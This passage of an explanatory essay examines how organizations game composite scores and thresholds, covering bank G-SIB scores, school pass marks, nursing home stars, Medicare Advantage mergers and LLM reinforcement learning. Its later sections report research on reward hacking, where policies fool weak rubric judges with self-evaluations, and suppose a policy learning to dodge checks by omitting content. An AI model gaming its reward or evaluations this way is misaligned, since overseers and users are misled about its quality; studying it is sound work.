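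England had also published ambulance results before the star ratings began, but only three trusts had met the target by then. This suggests that the target and the published figures weren't enough by themselves. The false records weaken the ambulance evidence, because altered times could explain part of England's lead over Wales.

The evidence on hospital waiting times is stronger. Bevan and Hamblin summarize several studies in which waits fell dramatically in England but initially got longer in Wales and Scotland. England stayed ahead afterwards. However, a comparison of five countries linked England's improvement to large increases in funding as well as to targets and strict management, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ratings alone. These studies also don't show how much of the gain came at the expense of patients whom the targets didn't cover.

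A public label can create a strong threshold even when no money depends on it. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in which researchers published a report ranking 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, gave managers at a second set of hospitals a private report, and gave a third set no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the others. Their market share did not change, and their managers had not expected it to, but managers of hospitals with poor results worried about their hospitals' reputations.

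Bevan and Hamblin conclude that managers would probably ignore a rating that gave them no reason to game it. They argue that weakening the incentive would also lose the improvement that ratings produce, so governments should keep strong ratings and include checks against gaming from the start.

### Banks just below a capital threshold

The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and banking supervisors, gives the largest banks a composite score for how much damage their failure could do to the financial system. Banks with a composite score of at least 130 basis points are global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and must hold extra capital.

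The score has 13 indicators in five categories, each category worth 20%. Each indicator measures the bank's share of an activity among the largest banks. The score is the weighted sum of these shares, expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank that scores from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk. From 230 to 329, the requirement is 1.5%. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

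One indicator, with a weight of 6.67%, is the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives. These are contracts, such as interest-rate swaps, that banks trade directly with customers or each other. The notional amount is the sum the parties use to calculate payments, and it is usually much larger than what either side could lose.

If a bank has 8% of this market, the indicator contributes about 53 basis points to its score. If the bank cuts its derivatives by 20% and its competitors change nothing, the contribution falls to about 43. A bank that would have scored 235 now scores 225 and avoids the higher requirement. The bank only needs the lower figure at the end of the financial year, because that is when the Committee measures this indicator.

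In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tested whether banks do this. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which accounted for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Fifteen of these banks typically scored just below a threshold, by 40 basis points or less. The other 55 were above a threshold or far from one. If the score caused year-end cuts, the 15 banks just below a threshold should have started making larger cuts when the capital requirements began in 2016.

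Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end, compared with the quarters on either side. By 2019, the cuts in the group just below a threshold had grown to more than 20%, while those in the other group had hardly changed. After adjusting for country, size, capital and type of business, Naylor and colleagues estimate that being just below a threshold added 8 percentage points to the cut. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of these derivatives, so the score reduced them by about €30 trillion each year, which is around 5% of the world total and half of the year-end fall.

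Banks gamed this indicator despite its small weight because, near a threshold, a small change in the total score can save them billions. They can also change their derivative positions quickly. Cutting a loan book or selling a foreign subsidiary might lower the score as much, but would be harder to reverse in January.

Banks just above a threshold made smaller cuts than those just below. Naylor and colleagues suggest that banks above the threshold expect supervisors to use their judgment and return them to the higher band if they drop below it only briefly. If so, the possibility of human review discourages some gaming, though the study didn't test this directly.

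### How strong the bank evidence is

Comparing the two groups before and after 2016 makes this better evidence than a year-end fall alone. Holiday slowdowns and other rules that use year-end figures could also cause a fall, but neither gives banks just below a G-SIB threshold a special reason to shrink. Trading didn't simply move to competitors either, since banks in the other group did not make smaller year-end cuts to take up the business.

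The result is less certain for 2020 and 2021, when the estimated difference was still about 5 percentage points but no longer statistically significant. Fewer banks in the first group were just below a threshold by 2021, but Naylor and colleagues kept each bank in the same group throughout. They also found larger year-end cuts in repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities, but that estimate was only marginally significant.

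The effect may also be smaller than reported. As printed, the study's formula adds the fourth quarter's shortfall against the third quarter to its shortfall against the following first quarter, then divides by the average of those two quarters. If derivatives went from 100 to 90 and back to 100, the formula would give a fall of 20% instead of 10%. The rest of the paper treats the figures as ordinary percentages, so this may be a misprint. But if the calculations used the printed formula, the €30 trillion would be closer to €15 trillion.

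Three financial industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Committee they did not believe its proposal rested on robust evidence of such behaviour. Their members would bear the cost of new reporting rules, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. However, the comparison over time is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanations, and the Federal Reserve has independently noticed that scores cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end.

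The cuts also affect banks that don't make them. Each indicator measures a bank's share of the total, so when one bank shrinks its position, the other banks' scores rise. Earlier research on European banks, which Naylor and colleagues cite, estimated that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end reductions. Three of them avoided being classed as G-SIBs.

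### Yearly averages and smaller steps

The first remedy is to measure banks throughout the year. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages, preferably of daily values. Suppose a bank whose derivatives are otherwise steady cuts them by 20% for the last five of 250 business days. This lowers the year-end value by 20% but the daily average by only 0.4%.

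| Basis of the figure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Year-end value | 20% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 5% |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 1.7% |
| Average of daily values | 0.4% |

If the average used only quarter-end or month-end values, a bank could still make temporary cuts at each of those dates. With daily averages, it would have to stay smaller for most of the year, which is much closer to what regulators want.

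Some evidence for this remedy comes from the leverage ratio, a rule that compares a bank's capital with its total exposure. European banks could calculate the ratio from their quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to average their daily positions. Research that Naylor and colleagues review found that the European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the banks that had to use averages.

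Daily figures are expensive to produce for some indicators. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes daily averages for over-the-counter derivatives and other items that American G-SIBs can change easily, and monthly averages for items such as assets that are hard to value. The Basel Committee warned that using different frequencies could shift gaming to the indicators measured less often. This risk is smaller if those indicators are also the hardest to change quickly, which the Federal Reserve expects them to be.

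The second remedy is to make each jump smaller. American G-SIBs calculate a score by the Basel method and another by a domestic formula, and must meet whichever capital requirement is higher. For the domestic score, the Federal Reserve proposes replacing 100-point bands with 20-point bands, and steps of 0.5 percentage points with steps of 0.1. For scores of 190 or more, the requirement would be

1% + 0.1% × ⌈(score − 189) / 20⌉,

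where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bank that goes from 229 to 230 would then move from 1.2% to 1.3%, instead of from 1% to 1.5%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, crossing the line would cost it $1 billion of capital instead of $5 billion.

Smaller steps spread the incentive out without reducing it overall. Suppose a bank can briefly lower its score by 10 points, and its score is equally likely to be anywhere in a band. With the wide bands, the bank drops below a threshold 10% of the time and saves 0.5 percentage points when it does. With the narrow bands, it drops below one half the time and saves 0.1. The average saving is 0.05 percentage points in both cases. Banks in the middle of the old bands would gain a reason to reduce their scores, which is useful if the reductions are real. The daily averages, not the narrower bands, make brief reductions nearly worthless.

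The Basel reform is now further along than the American one. Under the 2024 proposal, the use of averages would start in January 2027. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on window-dressing on 16 October, along with a new consultation on the scoring method. The Federal Reserve published its proposal in March 2026 and took comments until June. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize the framework shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that she expected a vote on risk-based capital rules for larger banks by the end of the year. A day later, Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, still described the American changes as possible. There are no results yet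 from scoring G-SIBs with both remedies in place.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools can choose which pupils to help. No Child Left Behind, an American law from 2002, judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with fifth-graders who had similar earlier scores but took it in 2001, before the law.

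Pupils in the middle of the distribution did better in both reading and mathematics after the law took effect. The lowest-scoring pupils did not improve, and the evidence for the highest-scoring ones was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own accountability system in 1996. They conclude that the choice of proficiency standard affects how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities.

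The study didn't measure how teachers spent their time, so the explanation is an inference from test scores. The lowest-scoring pupils might also have needed more help than a school could provide in one year, even if it had divided its attention equally. Still, the pattern fits the example at the start of this section, where an extra point was worth very little for a pupil far below the pass mark.

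The middle pupils' higher scores may reflect real learning, which makes this case different from a bank's year-end cut. But the pass rate can rise whether or not the pupils furthest behind have gained anything, and a school that paid attention only to that rate would have little reason to find out whether they had.

### How GRPO treats easy and hard problems

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one also has a threshold. A solution with one small mistake at the end earns the same 0 as one that makes no sense. Under GRPO, this reward gives problems of medium difficulty the most influence on training.

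Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p. In a large group of responses, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct response therefore has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring the signs, the expected size of the advantage is

p√((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

This is 1 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.2 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The gap is larger in small groups, where all the responses often get the same reward and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. The table includes results for groups of eight.

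| Success rate | Expected size in a large group | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Expected size in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.60 | 43% | 0.42 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.20 | 92% | 0.05 |

In groups of eight, the medium problem therefore has about 18 times as much influence as the hard one. A weak signal is harmless at a success rate of 0.99, since there is little left to learn, but at 0.01 it means the policy learns nothing about correctness from most attempts.

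Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this imbalance. Without the division, the expected size in a large group would be 2p(1 − p), which is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, rather than five times.

The effect resembles what happened to Chicago's lowest-scoring pupils, but it isn't deliberate. A head teacher can choose to concentrate on pupils who are close to passing, whereas the imbalance in GRPO follows from comparing pass-or-fail rewards within a group.

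The policy is also more likely to learn to solve hard problems than the comparison with schools might suggest. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, whereas each correct response in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Teaching one pupil usually does much less for another than training on medium problems may do for harder ones. It may improve the policy's reasoning enough to solve them, and they then produce a stronger signal.

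Some developers deliberately concentrate training on problems that the model solves only some of the time. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards problems that the policy gets right in every attempt or in none, then samples more until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50%. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the discarded problems would have contributed nothing to training, so the method makes better use of each batch without losing any signal from hard problems.

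When none of the sampled answers in a group is correct, a composite reward can still push the policy toward short, tidy wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

### Length limits as thresholds

Length limits create thresholds in two ways. The software may cut off a response that reaches a maximum length before giving its answer, or the reward may give credit only to responses under a certain length. If policies behaved like the banks, many responses would end just below the limit.

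There is little evidence that language models trained against a length limit stop just below it, and some experiments suggest that they go far below it. Responses in Yuan and colleagues' experiment ended up far below the 2,800 tokens that still earned full credit, and Li and colleagues' Qwen3-4B wrote nine tokens when the limit was 200. A bank loses business when it shrinks, so it has a reason to stop just below a size threshold. A model that rarely solves a problem loses little by making a very short guess. A model's response lengths also vary at random, so staying close to a limit is risky.

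Two other results are more consistent with clustering, but neither establishes it. With Li and colleagues' gated reward, responses averaged 175 tokens, just under the 200-token limit, but that average could come from a mixture of very short and very long responses. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit made medical answers 42% shorter, which is close to what would happen if most answers filled the available space. But the lower limit could also have cut off the longest answers and discouraged others like them.

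A graded penalty increases gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. In *DAPO*, responses up to 16,384 tokens have no length penalty. The penalty then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where the software cuts the response off. A response of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, loses 0.5. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

This result gives only modest support for a graded penalty, because Yu and colleagues added their changes one after another and the gain may depend on the order. They also didn't compare the graded penalty with a sudden one at the same length. Before adding the graded penalty, they stopped training on responses that hit the length limit, which raised the score from 30% to 36%. They argue that penalizing such responses can discourage sound reasoning just because it was too long.

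Yuan and colleagues also used a graded length reward, but accuracy collapsed when they added it to the other rewards with equal weights. The reward sloped only over the last 200 of 3,000 tokens, or 7% of the maximum length, compared with 20% in *DAPO*. A wider slope might have helped, but the two experiments also used different models and rewards, so comparing them doesn't show how gradual a length penalty should be.

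## Improving the report instead of the performance

The ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times came closer to the target without reaching any patient sooner. An organization can do the same with a composite score when it reports some of the components itself and outsiders measure the others. Changing a figure usually takes less effort than changing the work behind it, so self-reported components tend to offer the easiest points.

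### How nursing homes got their stars

CMS gives American nursing homes one to five stars. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, describe how it combined three components in the years they studied, 2009 to 2013. Independent inspectors visited each home, and their findings set its starting rating. The homes themselves reported the other two components, staffing and a set of quality measures. These could add or remove stars:

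overall rating = inspection stars + self-reported components with five stars − self-reported components with one star.

The overall rating had to stay between one and five stars, and a home with one inspection star could get no more than two. A home with three inspection stars could get anywhere from one to five overall, depending on what it reported. Raising a self-reported component from two stars to four changed nothing, so a home gained by reaching five or getting above one.

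Homes had a financial reason to want the extra stars. In California, the average profit per resident per day was $10.44 at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes. For a home with 87 residents, about the average size, the difference comes to roughly $200,000 a year. Some of that difference may not come from the rating, since good management could improve both quality and profit.

The share of homes that reported four or five stars for quality measures grew from about 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2013. The share with four or five stars overall grew from 35% to 55%, while the distribution of inspection stars stayed the same. This contrast is only weak evidence of inflated reporting, because CMS awards inspection stars by rank within each state, so their distribution would stay the same even if every home improved.

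### Checking the self-reports against complaints

Han and colleagues needed a measure of quality that the homes didn't report themselves, so they used patient complaints to California's health department for 1,219 homes. If a home had earned its extra stars, it should have drawn fewer complaints than homes with the same inspection rating and no extra stars. The table gives the average number of complaints.

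| Inspection stars | No stars gained or lost | Gained one star | Gained two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.98 | 6.99 | Not possible |
| 2 | 6.27 | 6.01 | 8.39 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 4.94 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 2.83 | Not possible |
| 5 | 2.42 | Not possible | Not possible |

Complaints fell steadily as inspection stars rose, but the extra stars that homes gained through their own reports made little difference. Homes that went from three stars to five this way averaged 4.06 complaints, compared with 2.42 for homes that already had five from the inspectors. Among homes with four inspection stars, however, those that gained a fifth had significantly fewer complaints, so some of the reported improvement was probably real. The complaint counts don't reflect how serious each complaint was.

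Han and colleagues also found that self-reported ratings correlated at only about 0.2 with inspection ratings from the same year, and at −0.09 with those from the next year. This is weaker evidence than the complaints, because a composite's components are meant to measure different things, so a low correlation between them isn't necessarily a sign of cheating.

To estimate how many homes inflated their ratings, the researchers picked out 1,345 yearly records in which the home seemed to have reported honestly. Each of these homes had gained no stars from its own reports and had fewer complaints than the median for homes reporting similar results. The researchers used this group to estimate how a home's size, ownership and other characteristics relate to its overall rating. They then predicted the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 records could plausibly have, and flagged the records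 whose actual rating was higher.

The method flagged 184 records, which is 6% of the suspect records and 4% of all records. With a 90% confidence interval instead of a 95% one, it flagged 379, or 12.5% of the suspect records. Han and colleagues chose the most conservative statistics they could, but the true share could still be below 6%. The honest group included only homes that had gained nothing from their self-reports, so the model can misclassify a home that earned its extra stars as one that invented them.

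### What payroll records changed

In 2018, CMS began calculating the staffing component from payroll records, which auditors can check. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported that year that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. False reporting doesn't explain all of that gap, because the old form covered only the two weeks before an inspection, when a home could have had extra staff on duty.

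Later payroll data show that nursing homes temporarily add staff and reduce patient numbers around inspections. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) compares days around an inspection with ordinary days at the same home. On the day of the largest response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Admissions were 9% lower. Homes also sent 4% more patients away temporarily, mostly to hospitals, and took them back within two weeks. Nearly all of these measures returned to normal as soon as the inspectors left, much as banks' derivatives return after the end of the year.

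Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but the timing of some responses suggests that homes may know when to expect one. Payroll records make it harder to invent staff, but a home can still bring in real staff for a few days. This barely changes a staffing figure averaged over a whole quarter, but it can affect what inspectors see.

Even so, the inspection rating remains useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender used the distance from patients' homes to highly rated and poorly rated nursing homes to separate the effect of the home from differences in the patients who choose it. Staying at a home with an above-median inspection rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5% of the average risk. The effect was stronger among homes that increased their staffing less for inspections. When most homes make similar temporary improvements for inspections,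 the ratings overstate the quality of them all but can still rank them roughly correctly.

It is less clear whether homes responded to payroll checks by inflating the quality measures, which still depend largely on assessments that the homes complete. In *Assessing Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare*, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared homes' reports with hospital bills and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that put residents in hospital with a major injury. Those falls happened from 2011 to 2015, so they show that the measure was unreliable before the switch but can't show whether homes shifted their misreporting to it afterwards. Testing for that shift would require the same comparison before and after 2018, and the evidence would be stronger if underreporting increased more at homes that had lost staffing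 stars.

### A university's class sizes

An outsider can also expose a false report by checking it against other records. In 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, checked the figures behind Columbia's second place in the US News ranking of American universities. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public directory and put the share between 62.7% and 66.9%. Columbia later admitted errors and gave a figure of 57%, and US News moved the university to 18th place.

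Publishing the underlying records helps only if someone has a reason to read them. US News could have checked the class-size figure against the directory for years, but nobody there had done so.

### Moving members across the bonus line

An organization can also raise a component score by changing whom it counts, without falsifying any data. Medicare Advantage insurers did this on a large scale. One contract between an insurer and CMS can include many health plans in several states. CMS rates the contract as a whole, so every plan in it gets the same star rating.

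*Star Ratings and the Quality Bonus Program*, from the American Institutes for Research, gives an example of how much a fourth star is worth to an insurer. In a county where Medicare pays at most $1,000 per member per month, an insurer offers to provide coverage for $800. With three stars, the insurer keeps half of the $200 difference and receives $900. With four stars, a bonus raises the maximum by 5% to $1,050 and the insurer keeps 65% of the $250 difference, so it receives $962.50, which is $62.50 more per member per month.

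Until 2020, an insurer could get that bonus for members of a low-rated contract by merging it into a high-rated one. CMS applied the surviving contract's rating to everyone, and the insurer could choose which contract survived, knowing both ratings in advance. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2018), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how UnitedHealth merged two contracts with 380,000 members into a four-star contract with 20,000. At $62.50 a month each, the bonus for the 380,000 members would be $285 million a year.

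MedPAC counted 120,000 members who moved to bonus status through mergers at the end of 2013, and 1.4 million at the end of 2017. The total over those years was 4.17 million, more than a fifth of everyone in Medicare Advantage. The two largest insurers accounted for nearly 90% of that total. More than 70% of members were in plans with at least four stars in 2018, but without the mergers the share could have been as low as 50%.

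If the new members' results later lowered the surviving contract's score, the insurer could merge again. Humana had combined 19 other contracts into one that eventually had nearly 800,000 members in 35 states. When that contract fell to 3.5 stars, Humana merged it into a four-star contract with 50,000 members. MedPAC found six contracts that had reached four stars through a merger, fallen below four stars and then gone through another merger.

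The mergers also misled people choosing a plan. At the end of 2017, one insurer merged a Missouri contract into a Virginia one. Medicare's website then showed Missourians the Virginia rating, even though CMS had just calculated a separate rating for Missouri. Of the 17 mergers that year that lifted a contract to four stars, only one combined contracts that shared any territory.

### Averaging the merged ratings

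Congress changed the rule in 2018. Since January 2020, a merged contract has received the average of the old contracts' ratings, weighted by enrollment. If UnitedHealth's larger contracts had 3.5 stars each, for example, their average with the small four-star contract would be about 3.53, too low for a bonus. Fierce Healthcare's *Budget deal will dampen Medicare Advantage bonus payments* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected the change to save $520 million over ten years.

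The new averaging rule prevents a tiny contract from lifting a huge one, but MedPAC's *Redesigning the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program* (2019) confirms that more balanced mergers can still produce unwarranted bonuses. In MedPAC's example, a 4.5-star contract merges with a 3.5-star contract of the same size. The average is likely to be four stars, so all the members bring a bonus, whereas only half did before the merger.

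MedPAC wanted CMS to keep rating different areas separately after a merger, and eventually to rate every contract by local market. A merger would then have no effect on the score. But smaller areas have fewer members, so insurers would have to survey more people and review more medical records to get reliable figures.

Insurers can still move members into highly rated contracts. Healthcare Dive describes a Humana strategy called "contract diversification", which reassigns plans to different contracts so that more members end up in highly rated ones. Humana told investors that it expected a "tailwind" from this strategy in 2026 and 2027. *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Humana's ratings then rose sharply in October 2026. The company had also worked to close gaps in care and reach more members, so the rise can't be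 attributed to moving members alone.

The incentive remains large, with bonus payments of at least $12.7 billion in 2025. It also affects many contracts close to the four-star threshold. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses* followed 552 contracts from 2015 to 2025 and found that they crossed that threshold 1.6 times on average, about equally often in each direction.

Insurers can also change whom they count within a single measure. AIR points out that diagnosing more borderline cases of diabetes could raise the share of diabetic members with controlled blood sugar. If 700 of 1,000 diabetic members have controlled blood sugar, adding 100 mild cases whose blood sugar is also controlled would raise the share from 70% to 73% without helping any of the original 1,000. An insurer might also encourage dissatisfied members to join a do-not-survey list. AIR presents these as risks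 and doesn't estimate how often they happen.

### Whether members were worse off

The mergers let researchers test the ratings, because members moved to a higher-rated contract without choosing it. *The Relationship Between Medicare Advantage Star Ratings and Enrollee Experience* (Meyers, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of 21,405 members whose contracts merged at the end of 2015 with surveys of 345,897 whose contracts did not. A higher rating made no significant difference to 23 of 27 outcomes, such as getting needed care or having a claim denied.

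The other four results were mixed. For each additional star, 5.4 percentage points more members said pain did not interfere with their activities, and fewer gave their care the lowest score. But fewer gave customer service top marks, and fewer had a doctor who discussed physical activity with them. The researchers set a stricter standard of significance because they made many comparisons. Judging from the confidence intervals, only the pain result meets that standard.

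Members who moved therefore don't appear to have been worse off, but they gained little from their new contract's higher rating. A reply to the study, Mathematica's *Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*, argues that one year is too short for real changes in quality to appear. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge whether highly rated insurers provide better care, but it is a weaker defence of the bonuses, because insurers received them immediately.

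Mathematica adds that insurers must spend the bonuses on extra benefits, which would give members something in return. MedPAC disagrees. No rule requires insurers to spend all of the bonus money that way, and MedPAC's 2019 analysis found that plans newly eligible for bonuses passed on only a small share. The clearest losses fell on others. Everyone enrolled in Medicare's medical insurance, including people who had never joined a private plan, was paying about $1 a month toward the whole bonus program. Competitors that earned four stars through better care also lost part of their advantage.

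### When the judge gives undeserved credit

When a language model is trained on a rubric, the judge reads the response itself rather than a separate report, but the response can still look better than it is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work by He and colleagues, which found that models fooled the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers. These evaluations closely resemble a nursing home's self-reported star ratings.

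*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how much a policy gains from such mistakes. The researchers trained the same model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then checked the credits each judge had given. On medical responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

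Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the importance-weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

These percentages cover only new credit, and the undeserved share of all credit was lower. They also don't measure gaming directly. Suppose 1,000 criteria are uncredited, the policy learns to meet 100 of them, and the judge mistakenly credits 10% of the rest. The judge then gives 90 undeserved credits, or 47% of the new ones, even if the policy has done nothing to exploit the judge. If the policy learns only 50 of the 810 still uncredited criteria in the next period, the undeserved share rises to 60% at the same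 error rate.

However, random errors can't explain the whole result. A judge that erred at random would also withdraw undeserved credits at later checks, so those credits wouldn't keep accumulating. In the experiment, the reward from the weak judge kept rising after the reward based on the panel's verdicts had levelled off, so training was favouring responses that the weak judge overrated. The same pattern appeared in medical training with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

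HealthBench provided a further check on the medical runs because neither judge helped create it. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each configuration ran only once, so the exact steps could differ in another run.

### Three kinds of mistake

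The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For example, a response might give only a drug's dose when the criterion also required its daily maximum. In 35%, the judge credited the response with something it never stated, such as a reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something related but too vague or slightly different, such as a general mention of heart problems when the criterion named a specific condition.

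The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Those proportions also changed little during training, which suggests that policies were mostly producing more of the kind of text that judges already overrated, rather than discovering new tricks.

The most common grading mistake was missing one part of a criterion. This matters for the grouped rubrics described earlier, because their reward depends on the judge noticing any unmet condition. Combining criteria could lead a weak judge to give undeserved credit more often. Splitting them would make each check easier, but if the points were then added together, small items could again offset a missed decision. The researchers didn't test either change.

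### What a better judge could not fix

A strong judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained with the strong judge. Training with the strong judge did less damage, lowering overall quality on a seven-point scale by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

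After training, the medical model met 43% of the criteria that required something to be present, up from 28%. It met 50% of the lightly weighted criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content, down from 52%. A developer who sees quality fall may need to change the rubric rather than the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a stronger panel's would help show whether the problem is in the rubric or the judge.

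Checking every criterion with three models is expensive, so the researchers also proposed a cheaper warning sign. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and calculated the probability it would have assigned to the same text without the rubric. As a policy learns the rubric's requirements, the probabilities with and without the rubric get closer. In all four main runs, this measure of closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training, while the judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end.

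This helps in deciding when to stop training. But the panel's reward uses the same rubric, so the warning sign can't detect harm from a goal that the rubric omits.

### Could a policy avoid being assessed?

The Medicare Advantage mergers suggest that a policy might also learn to avoid situations where a component would count against it. Suppose a reward checks drug doses for accuracy, but only when a response mentions one. A policy that often gets doses wrong could escape the penalty by never mentioning them, and GRPO would reinforce those responses. A score for the share of correct sentences has a similar weakness, because leaving out a difficult sentence can raise the share.

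*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does not test this prediction. The software chose the prompts and the judge applied every criterion to every response, so the policy couldn't avoid being scored on any criterion. One could test the prediction by training one policy with the conditional dose check and another that also loses points for omitting a dose the user needs. If the first policy mentioned far fewer doses than the second, it would have learned to avoid the check.

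Leaving out a dose isn't always gaming, since a model that can't reliably produce the right one should not guess. So the test would have to count omissions where the model could have given the correct dose.

### Giving manipulable components less weight

Better records and stronger judges make a component harder to manipulate. A designer who can't obtain them can still reduce the component's weight, but reducing it too far could discard useful information, which even an inflated self-report may contain.

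In Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a designer wants to estimate something about an agent, such as a website's relevance or a borrower's reliability. The designer observes

x = η + mβγ,

where η (eta) is the true value, β is the weight the designer puts on x, γ (gamma) is the agent's ability to game, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. A higher weight gives agents more reason to inflate x. If they all inflated it equally, the designer could subtract the same amount from everyone. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability, because the designer can't tell a good agent from one who is good at gaming.

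Frankel and Kartik illustrate the result with three weights. Before anyone games the measure, the data might justify a weight of 1. Once the designer uses that weight, agents game the measure and the data become less reliable. The designer lowers the weight, agents game less, and the process may settle at 0.7, the weight that the gamed data justify. But the best choice is lower still, perhaps 0.6.

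A nursing home example shows why. Suppose a regulator estimates each home's quality from an inspection and a self-report, with weights a and b. True quality has a variance of 1, and the inspection adds a random error that also has a variance of 1. The self-report would be perfectly accurate without gaming, but each home inflates it by b times its gaming ability, which has a variance of 2. Quality, inspection error and gaming ability are independent. After the regulator subtracts the average inflation, the mean squared error of its estimate is

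(1 − a − b)² + a² + 2b⁴.

The first term is variation in quality that the estimate misses, the second comes from inspection error, and the third comes from gaming. The fourth power appears because b determines both how much homes inflate their reports and how much the inflated reports affect the rating.

| Regulator's choice | Weight on inspection | Weight on self-report | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
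| Trust the self-report as if nobody games it | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Ignore the self-report | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Use the weights that the gamed data justify | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Commit to a lower weight on the self-report | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The naive choice is worse than having no data, which would give an error of 1. Ignoring the self-report is much better, but it wastes information. The last two rows illustrate Frankel and Kartik's point. At weights of 0.25 and 0.50, the regulator is already making the best use of the reports it receives. Reducing the second weight slightly therefore barely worsens how well the regulator uses them, but it makes every home's report more accurate.

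Lowering the self-report's weight from 0.50 to 0.49 would raise the error by only 0.00015 if homes kept gaming as before. But homes game less when the weight is lower, so the error falls by about 0.0046. The regulator should keep lowering the weight until the information lost with each further cut offsets the accuracy gained from less gaming, at a weight of about 0.42.

That choice is hard to maintain. Once homes game less, their reports become more informative, and a statistician who analysed them would recommend a weight of 0.59. If the regulator took that advice, gaming would increase again. A regulator that updated its weights from new data every year would drift back to 0.50, so it has to commit to leaving some useful information unused. Frankel and Kartik note that competing banks may be unable to make this commitment, because a bank that ignored some of the information in a credit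 score would lose out to competitors.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2020) studies several components at once, where each agent has a different true value and gaming ability on each component. Frankel and Kartik summarize Ball as finding that, under certain conditions, a designer who can commit should respond less to every component than the gamed data would justify. In the nursing home example, the inspection's weight instead rises slightly because homes can't game it.

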